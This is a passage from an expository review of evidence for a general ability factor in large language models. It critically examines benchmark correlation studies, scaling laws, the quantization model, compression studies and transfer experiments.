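*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

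A statistical model with only a general factor fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit by adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and letting three pairs of similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This result is compatible with that of Burnell and colleagues, because several correlated factors can describe much the same pattern as one general factor with smaller factors beneath it. The two studies also used different tasks, and the later one had no direct test of language modelling.

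Part of the contrast with people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which reduces random error and raises correlations. On the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, as nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Including such near-duplicates increases the share of variation that the first dimension captures.

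Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability", not intelligence. They left open whether it reflects achievement (mastery of material the models had already learned) or an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their data date from March 2024, and the data of Burnell and colleagues are at least a year older, so neither study included models that reason at length before answering.

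### Newer and more varied benchmarks

Epoch AI found a weaker general factor when it used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later. It included models with at least eight scores and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first principal component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and most were fairly similar, so no single kind of benchmark dominated it. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that share would imply a correlation of about 0.5, close to the usual figure for human test scores.

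The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to understanding video and to very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and practical tasks, which had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

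In another analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, though Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicted its rank in coding almost as well as it predicted its rank on another mathematics test. This small difference is better evidence of a broad general factor than the overall level of the correlations, because many things can raise all the correlations at once.

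### How release dates inflate correlations

Differences between model generations can make unrelated benchmarks correlate. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. The average score on both benchmarks is 30 for the old generation and 80 for the new one. In a table with equal numbers of old and new models, each generation's average is 25 points from the overall mean, so the variance between generations is 25² = 625 and the variance within them is 5² = 25. The correlation between the benchmarks is 625/650, or 0.96, solely because the old models score lower on both.

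Epoch AI warns that the range of models compared affects its own correlations. METR's time-horizon measure has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Studies of children have the same problem, because older children tend to do better on every test. Spearman included a section on "irrelevancies from age" in his 1904 paper. The effect can be much larger in AI, since benchmark scores can rise from near zero to near perfect in a few years.

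To measure the size of the general factor, Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen of the models had scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (a selection of the GPQA science questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores.

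He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from the line, so a model had a high value if it did well for its release date. Release dates alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. After this correction, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

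A general factor therefore remains among models of similar age. The 77% figure is only a rough guide to its strength, because the correction for date can remove too much or too little. If developers have been raising a single ability over the years, subtracting the trend removes part of what Krakauer wanted to measure. But two models released in the same week can differ a hundredfold in size and cost, and the larger one will usually do better on all five benchmarks. Removing that difference would require a separate control for model size.

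The choice of benchmarks also matters. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When he added MMLU-Pro to the other five benchmarks, only nine models had complete scores, and the first component accounted for about 62% of the variation. Nine models are too few to show that programming and difficult general knowledge are unrelated, but these results show how much a figure of 90% depends on the choice of tests and models.

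### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He dropped GPQA Diamond and analysed the other four benchmarks so that he would have more models in each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
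| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In Krakauer's account, developers had previously all relied on larger networks and more data, which raised every score together. They then began to specialise, and some models became much better at hard reasoning without improving as much at other tasks.

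The fall to 64% is based on four models, which is too few to support it. With two models, the first component captures 100% of the variation whatever the scores are, because two points always lie on a line. Four points always lie in a three-dimensional space, so four models give at most three nonzero components. The largest must capture at least a third of the variation, and will usually capture considerably more by chance.

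Krakauer used a permutation analysis to measure how large a share of the variation the first component can take by chance. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and recalculated the components each time. With 22 models, the first component took at least 45% of the variation in one shuffle out of 20. This threshold rose to 61% with eight models and 64% with seven. The four models of the last period produced a share that seven models reach by chance in one shuffle out of 20, and chance can produce even larger shares with four. The data for that period therefore cannot show whether the general factor was strong, weak or absent.

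Krakauer also reports that the second component's eigenvalue rose to 1.88, above the value of 1 that many researchers take as a sign of a real factor. This number cannot be on the usual scale, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the variance accounts for 2.56, leaving 1.44 for all the others. His table appears to multiply each second eigenvalue by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. Undoing this gives about 1.41. In shuffled data for seven models, the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.51 in one case out of 20. Krakauer did not run the permutation analysis on the last period, because it had too few models, and he accepts that its second factor is unconfirmed. He found no significant second factor in any of the seven analyses he did run.

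His better evidence for a decline comes from the two middle periods, which have seven models each. Between them, the first component's share on all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%. Both shares are well above what shuffling produces, so a general factor existed in both periods, but the drop could still be due to chance. If the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.90 in a sample of eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. The later average correlation of 0.73 on four benchmarks is well inside that range. Averaging over several pairs makes the estimate only somewhat more precise, because all the pairs come from the same few models.

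Even if the decline is real, specialisation may not be the cause. The earlier period includes models as far apart in ability as Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus. If later models were closer in overall ability, the correlations between benchmarks would fall even if nothing else had changed, just as height predicts success poorly among professional basketball players, who are all tall. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach 100%, the remaining differences between models depend more on flawed questions and luck.

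Krakauer considers a change in the direction of the general factor more important than the fall in its share. When he added models in order of release, DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which he takes as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence had changed. But directions 6.4 degrees apart are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.994. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set rotated the component by 5.6 degrees, so much of the change reflects one unusual model.

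### Negative correlations beneath the general factor

To look for specialisation, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and recalculated the correlations. Seven of the ten became negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which getting better at one kind of task makes a model worse at another.

The subtraction produces most of this pattern by itself. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so after the subtraction each model's five remaining values add up to almost zero. If one of them is high, the others have to be lower on average. For *M* benchmarks with equal variation, this makes the average correlation −1/(*M* − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. An average close to the observed −0.24 would therefore appear whether or not improving at one task makes a model worse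 at another.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs are positive, so the positive pairs are more informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that did better on competition mathematics than their overall level predicted also tended to do better than predicted on difficult science questions. This suggests smaller groups of related abilities beneath the general factor, as psychologists find in people.

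Krakauer also asks whether these groups come from the networks' design or from the particular models in his sample. He compared the two middle periods. On the four-benchmark set, four of the six remaining correlations kept the same sign. But all four were negative, and with four benchmarks the subtraction forces the average remaining correlation down to about −0.33, so such agreement is likely even by chance. On the five-benchmark set, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the periods. The groups may therefore be unstable, though samples of seven models can also produce swings this large.

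### One ability or many

The statistical claim is well supported for the language models that developers train and release. Studies using different models, benchmarks and methods have found mostly positive correlations between scores, and Krakauer's correction for release dates weakened the pattern without removing it. How much of the variation one dimension captures is less certain, with estimates from about half to 90% depending on the tests and models. The claim also holds less well when people are included, as the four-axis version of the ECI showed.

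Models released within a few months of one another show a general factor, which Krakauer describes as the strongest evidence against a "purely statistical" explanation. This is evidence that the correlations don't come only from progress over time. But developers working in the same month have very different budgets, and unequal budgets alone can produce a general factor, as in the example of ten unrelated tasks. We would therefore also expect a general factor among models of the same age in the contingent world.

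Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be strange if any improvement carried over to everything. It adds that this training might still generalise well, in which case the spending would fit the deep world too. A developer could buy accountancy data because it is a convenient way to raise general ability, or because nothing else improves a model's accountancy.

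The correlations fit three explanations equally well. Krakauer's average correlation is 0.71 after the correction for dates. A single ability could produce that average if each of the five benchmarks had a loading of 0.84 on it. Thomson's model could produce it if each benchmark drew at random on 71% of a large pool of independent elements. Five unrelated abilities could also produce it if the overall effort developers put into their models varied about 1.6 times as widely as the extra effort they put into particular tasks. These explanations differ in what would happen if a developer trained one model only on competition mathematics. With a single ability, all five scores would rise. With Thomson's elements, the other four scores would rise to the extent that they drew on the elements the training had improved. With unrelated abilities, the other four would not rise.

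## What scaling shows about a single underlying quantity

Scaling studies are closer to experiments than score tables are. Score tables cover only the models that developers chose to release, so they cannot show why the scores rose together. In a scaling study, a developer trains several networks by the same recipe, changes only their size or the amount of training text, and measures the effect. Larger language models do better on tasks that seem unrelated, and the improvement is regular enough to predict. This is probably the best argument that training raises one general ability, but a collection of separate skills can produce the same regularity.

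### The scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Pretraining changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

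In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this average falls predictably as networks grow and train on more text. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula, which comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

*L*(*s*, *t*) ≈ *E* + *A*/*s*^α + *B*/*t*^β.

Here *L* is the loss, *s* is the number of weights and *t* is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from networks they have already trained. The loss is the sum of a floor that no network can get below, a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited data.

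Suppose the floor is 1.7 bits, each penalty is 0.4 bits, and both exponents are 1/3. The loss is then 2.5 bits. A network with eight times as many weights has half the size penalty, because 8^(1/3) is 2, so its loss is 2.3 bits. Without more data, even an infinitely large network could not get below 2.1 bits. Training takes roughly 6*st* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade size against data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, as compute grows, the loss is lowest when developers increase the two in proportion.

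### One objective and many abilities

Predicting text well requires much more than grammar. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants to predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists has to know a lot of physics. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", a network has to do arithmetic, because memorising every possible sum would be extremely inefficient. Internet text contains the results of almost every kind of human thinking, so a network should get better at imitating those kinds of thinking as it gets better at predicting the text.

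*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) recounts that Alec Radford and colleagues enlarged language models in 2019 and saw improvements in summarising, drawing inferences and judging the sentiment of a text, among other tasks. The models were still trained only to predict the next word.

The argument for general intelligence is that a developer who doubles *s* and *t* doesn't decide how much effort to spend on arithmetic or summarising, and the same computation improves both. This shared improvement also fits Sutton's observation in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more computation tend to work best. In Epoch AI's contingent world, by contrast, scores rise together because developers choose to work on every ability.

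A precise version of the argument would identify the single quantity *G*(θ) with the loss. Every benchmark score would then rise as the loss falls, and two networks with the same loss on the same text would have the same score on every benchmark. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by comparing benchmark scores with computation and with loss.

### Computation and scores within model families

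*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected test scores for 77 openly available base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

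The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was close to an average of all the tests. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

They then compared each model's position on these components with the computation used to train it. Within a family, they found

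*S* ≈ *a* × log(*C*) + *b*,

where *S* is the model's position on a component, *C* is the computation, and *a* and *b* are constants for that family. Multiplying the computation by ten therefore adds the same amount to *S* each time. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so one family may need several times as much as another to reach the same *S*.

By fitting only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools or software. They also predicted when models would start to succeed at some tasks on which small models scored close to chance. With enough models in the data, these abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, though they had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size.

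For the first component, the straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. This shows that the component rises steadily with computation, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the rise, because many families contain only three to five models. If three evenly spaced models have values of 1, 2 and 4, a straight line explains 96% of the variation, even though the second step is twice as large as the first.

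The second and third components also generally changed with computation within model families, so more computation moved models along several dimensions at once, of which the general component was only the largest. Ruan and colleagues also identified programming ability as the main driver of success at agent tasks, which a single average would have hidden.

### Compression and benchmark scores

A network's loss also measures how well it can compress text, using the same kind of coding that Goldblum and colleagues applied to labels. If the network gives a text a probability of *p*, the text can be encoded in about −log₂ *p* bits. A 1,000-character text with a probability of 2^(−600) therefore takes about 600 bits, or 0.6 bits per character.

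Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the old idea that compression and intelligence are closely linked. They measured how well 31 models compressed web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. They used recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

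The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each area. The models came from many organisations and had different designs and training data, so the correlation was not limited to one model family. It also held for most individual benchmarks.

But Huang and colleagues compared scores on each ability with compression of its own kind of text, such as programming with code and mathematics with mathematics papers, because a model that compresses one kind of text well may not compress another well. A model that predicts code accurately will tend to write good code whether or not it has a general ability. A stronger test would be whether, among models trained on different mixtures of text, how well a model compresses code predicts its scores in law or common sense.

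A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its abilities more broadly. When researchers at DeepSeek added multiple-choice questions to a model's training, the model gained more than 10 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Its score did not change on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answers.

Later work found that the relationship was not always a straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with several newer coding models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were too narrow, since all of them asked for Python code, and that some models were losing marks for how they formatted their answers. The marking program could not extract any code from 136 of the answers given by one small model, StarCoder2-3B.

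They therefore gave every model a short extra round of training on answer formats, using fewer than 5,000 examples, which reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers to one. They also widened the tests to several programming languages and to explaining code, repairing it and predicting its behaviour. The logarithm of the average score then correlated with bits per character at −0.956. On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

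A single quantity could produce either curve, so the problem with formats matters more. Two models with similar programming ability can get very different scores for reasons that have little to do with programming.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that compression alone does not determine what a system understands. A program that makes .zip files exploits structure in a text, such as repeated strings, without understanding what the text is about. Two language models could also reach the same number of bits per character, one by remembering more facts and the other by reasoning better.

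### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues propose a model in which the loss falls smoothly even though networks have no general ability. They suppose that predicting text depends on many small, separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and a network has either learned it or not. Quanta are like the elements in Thomson's model in size and number, but networks learn them in a fixed order, starting with the most useful.

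The model needs two more assumptions. First, each prediction depends on one skill. Second, a few skills are needed very often and most are needed rarely, so that the frequency of the *k*th skill is

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α + 1),

where ζ(α + 1) is the sum of *k*^(−(α+1)) over all *k*, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. The exponent α here describes how quickly the frequencies fall.

Let the loss on a prediction be *b* before the network learns the relevant skill and *a* afterwards. A network with the first *n* skills has a loss of *a* on every prediction that uses them and *b* on the rest. Its average loss is therefore *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the total frequency of the skills it lacks. For large *n*, the sum of *k*^(−(α+1)) from *n* + 1 upwards is close to the area under the same curve, which is *n*^(−α)/α. So

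*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *n*^(−α) / (α × ζ(α + 1)).

The loss above the floor *a* is proportional to *n*^(−α), which is the same kind of curve as in the scaling law.

With α = 1, which makes the arithmetic easiest, the most common skill is needed for 61% of predictions, the second most common for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. Suppose the loss is 5 bits without the right skill and 1 bit with it.

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Average loss (bits) |
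|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0024 |

From 10 skills onwards, each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the loss above the floor to about a tenth. When the network learns its eleventh skill, its loss on predictions that need that skill drops from 5 bits to 1, but those predictions are so rare that the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. The average therefore improves steadily even though each skill appears all at once.

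To connect skills with size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights. A network with twice as many weights then learns twice as many skills, and the loss falls as *s*^(−α). For data, they assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. If the minimum is 100 and α = 1, a million training examples are enough for about 78 skills and 100 million for about 780. Because 100 times as much data teaches only 10 times as many skills, the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(α + 1).

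### Perfect correlation without a shared skill

The quantization model also produces correlated benchmark scores. Suppose task A needs skills 20, 50 and 80, task B needs skills 30, 60 and 90, and each skill is worth a third of the marks. Networks that have learned the first 10, 40, 70 and 100 skills score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on both tasks, so the scores are perfectly correlated even though the tasks have no skill in common.

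In this model, one number, *n*, determines every score, so *n* fully satisfies the condition for *G*(θ) and the statistical claim is true. But the mechanistic claim is false, because *n* is only a count of what the network has learned. Training on broad text raises nearly every score because the text contains examples of nearly every skill, while training on task A alone would not improve the score on task B.

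This weakens the argument that, since developers do not choose which skills to improve, scaling must raise a general ability. Developers do choose a huge mixture of text, and every extra token or weight is spread over the skills in that mixture. Enlarging a network and its training data could be another way of raising the general level of effort *E* in the example of ten unrelated tasks.

The perfect correlation depends on the fixed order. If one developer trains on far more program code than another, programming skills become more frequent in its data and move up the order. Two networks could then have the same number of skills but different strengths. Comparing networks from developers with different data is therefore more informative than comparing networks within one family.

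### Looking for the separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first checked their model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network must determine whether a particular set of three binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask uses a different set and so needs its own computation, and the researchers made some subtasks far more common than others. They trained small networks of various sizes on all the subtasks. The average loss fell along a smooth power law, while individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, roughly in order of frequency.

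This shows that separate skills can produce a scaling law, but the researchers built the separation into the problem. They also looked for separate skills in real language, using Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 17%, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

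The results for individual tokens were less clear than those for the artificial subtasks. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a single skill. On most, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many skills, but a gradual improvement in one general ability would look the same. The sharp drops are not conclusive either, because each size had only one training run, so some of the drops could be noise.

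They also tried to identify the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. If two tokens had similar patterns, the network was probably using some of the same weights to predict both. An algorithm then grouped the tokens by these patterns, and many of the groups made sense. One contained numbers that each continued a sequence, as 4 follows 1, 2, 3.

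The algorithm had to produce as many groups as the researchers asked for, so the existence of groups is not evidence of separate skills. The sizes of the groups are a better test. The scaling exponent implies that they should fall with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That agrees with the prediction, but it also allows any α between about 0.04 and 0.44, a range that covers very different scaling laws. A tenfold increase in skills would remove 9% of the loss above the floor if α were 0.04 and 64% if it were 0.44.

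Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. They also accept that skills may depend on one another. If hundreds of later skills all required the same early one, their theory would be somewhat closer to one with a common core. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) drops part of their account. It derives the power law of frequencies from more basic assumptions about data, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Average performance could still improve smoothly without a general ability.

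### How much of the correlation comes from size

If model size drives the correlations between benchmarks, controlling for size should shrink them. In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models. He used 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and recognising a shape from the code that draws it.

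The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted the score from the number of weights, and kept only the differences between the actual scores and the curve. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, this drop would reduce the first dimension's share of the variation from 66% to 51%. Size therefore explains part of the positive correlation between tasks, but a substantial part remains.

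The remainder may not be a general ability. Two models with 7 billion weights can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and Kearns did not control for those differences. Many models on the leaderboard are also adapted from the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from their sample, but Kearns kept every model with complete results, so a base model with hundreds of variants could strongly influence his correlations.

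Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion created by size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors together explain. His preferred statistical model, which lets size influence the factors and converts the scores with an S-shaped curve, gave two large factors instead.

| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor |
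|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72% | 16% |
| Converted | No | 41% | 37% |
| Converted | Yes | 41% | 36% |

The middle row undermines his explanation. The dominant factor disappeared when he converted the scores, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The conversion stretches differences between scores close to guessing. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, a rise from 30% to 35% counts nearly three times as much as one from 60% to 65%. Small differences between weak models, which are partly luck, therefore affect the result more.

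Two large factors would not rule out a general one. Both of Kearns's factors rise with size, so they are likely to be correlated, and there could still be a general factor above them. The dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was also a poor proxy for size, which accounted for only 47% of its variation.

The first factor rises early as models grow and mainly affects counting, reading tables and similar tasks. The second rises later and affects sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and affects tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Networks that learned separate groups of skills in order would show this pattern, but a single ability could also produce it if the three groups of tasks differed in difficulty, since harder tasks need more of the ability before scores start to rise.

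Kearns also compared how well different methods predicted models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each task, he fitted the prediction to the weakest 80% of models and tested it on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his factors, 1.47 with the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 with size alone. His factors' advantage over the components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods had much lower error than size alone, which shows that a model's results on other tasks contain information that its number of weights does not.

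### Skills that respond differently to size and data

Cai and colleagues measure scale with two numbers, model size and amount of training data, instead of combining them into one. They analysed 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Their analysis assumes that each model has several hidden skills, and that each skill depends on the family's starting level, the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The fit improved sharply as they increased the number of skills from one to three and levelled off after four, so they chose four. They named each skill after a benchmark that they assumed measured only that skill.

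| Skill | Effect of size | Effect of data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Each number is the rise in a skill when the logarithm of model size or data increases by one. All eight are positive, which supports the observation that scale improves every skill measured. But data matters nearly twice as much as size for mathematics, while size matters more than twice as much as data for common sense.

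With about 6.4 × 10²² operations available for training, the formula's optimum is 0.7 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion weights and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. The first network should beat the second at mathematics and lose to it at common sense, so no single quantity could rank them correctly on both. These predictions are extreme, because each network is at the edge of the range of data that the researchers allowed. They are also based on 285 models that were not trained as one experiment and differ in many other ways. According to Cai and colleagues, a 2025 study by Roberts and colleagues found a similar contrast, with knowledge tests favouring larger networks and reasoning tests favouring more data.

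The analysis also contains some evidence for a broader ability. Model families that were unusually good at logic and language puzzles for their size and data also tended to be good at mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5. Better training text or a better design could produce this pattern by improving either one general ability or many separate ones. Post-training had a narrower effect in Yi-1.5, the one family examined closely. Its chat versions were clearly better than its base versions at following instructions, but little different in the other three skills.

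Skills can respond differently to model size and training data and still look like one ability in most score tables. The two effects in the table add up to 1.20 for mathematics and 1.22 for common sense. A developer who multiplies size and data by the same factor, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, therefore raises both skills by almost the same amount, apart from a small adjustment in the formula. The difference between the skills appears only when developers scale size and data by different factors.

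## Whether training on one task improves others

Transfer experiments test whether learning one task improves performance on others. Researchers copy a trained network, train the copy on one kind of task, and measure how its scores on the other tasks change. Scaling cannot test this because it gives a network more practice at every task at once. Transfer experiments can also distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations between scores. The optimisation claim predicts that nearly all the scores will rise, even on tasks very unlike the training.

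### The design of a transfer experiment

Measuring whether training on one task improves another requires a control, because almost any further training changes how a network answers questions. Suppose a network scores 40% on law questions, and 50% after training on mathematics. Another copy of the original network, trained for equally long on neutral material with the same answer format, scores 47%. Only 3 of the 10 points then come from learning mathematics.

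In an ideal experiment, researchers would therefore start with several copies of one network, train each on a different domain with the same amount of computation, and test every copy on all the domains, including those very different from the one it was trained on. They would repeat each run several times, because small differences can be due to chance. They would also search all the training text, including the pretraining text, for leaked test questions.

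*GlyphBench* (2026) comes close to part of this design. It trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion weights, on games, mathematics or code. It then tested them on a separate collection of reasoning problems. But the code run used only 100 problems, and learning was slower and noisier than in the mathematics run. If the code-trained copy improved less on other tasks, it might be because it learned less during training.

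The check for leaked material is the hardest to carry out. Most recent transfer experiments use Qwen networks, whose pretraining text already included a lot of mathematics, code and science. The experiments therefore test whether more training in one domain improves performance in another that was already in the pretraining text, which is easier than improving performance on a task absent from all training.

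### Training only on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's full solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The other used reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and training made those with correct final answers more likely. The table gives scores in per cent.

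| Test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, common sense and similar (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

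Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on every test, as the optimisation claim predicts. Imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much (22 points, against 26 for reinforcement learning), but it lowered the programming and medicine scores and more than halved the average in the last row. A survey of more than 20 released models found a similar contrast. If mathematics scores tracked one underlying quantity, two copies with such similar gains in mathematics should not have moved in opposite directions on other tests.

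The planning score exaggerates the transfer. Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy to imitate shorter solutions without extended reasoning. It gained less than 5 points in mathematics, yet its planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, the highest of the three. The increase therefore has little to do with mathematical ability. The original network may have been able to answer many of the questions, but not in a form that the marking program accepted. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the four reasoning tests by an average of 21 points, but the average gain without the planning test is 9.5 points.

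The problem is worse in the researchers' summary measure, the Transferability Index. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. On other reasoning tasks, the index is about 80 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 742 for the third copy, even though the third copy got worse at programming and medicine. Without the planning test, the values fall to about 15 and −25.

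Positive transfer remains after reinforcement learning, but it is uneven. The network gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but fewer than 3 in medicine, which requires facts that practicing algebra doesn't teach.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it disturbs the network's internal activity less. On other reasoning tasks, their measure of disturbance was 3.5 after reinforcement learning and 6.7 after imitation. On the conversational and common-sense tests, it was almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though one copy's scores improved and the other's collapsed. The size of the disturbance therefore cannot fully explain the difference in transfer.

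### Transfer between six domains

A wider study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), found that how much training on one domain improves another depends on the domain being tested. It covered six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting what a program will do without running it. The researchers trained copies of two Qwen2.5 networks, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 examples from a single domain.

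The network's scores on mathematics, code and science improved even when it trained on other domains, but its scores on logic, simulation and tables barely improved unless it trained on them directly. Training on other domains also raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests much more than on harder ones.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports much the same pattern for Qwen3-4B-Base. The network gained about 20 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, whichever of four domains it trained on. Science scores improved somewhat, but logic and puzzle scores hardly changed when it trained on other domains.

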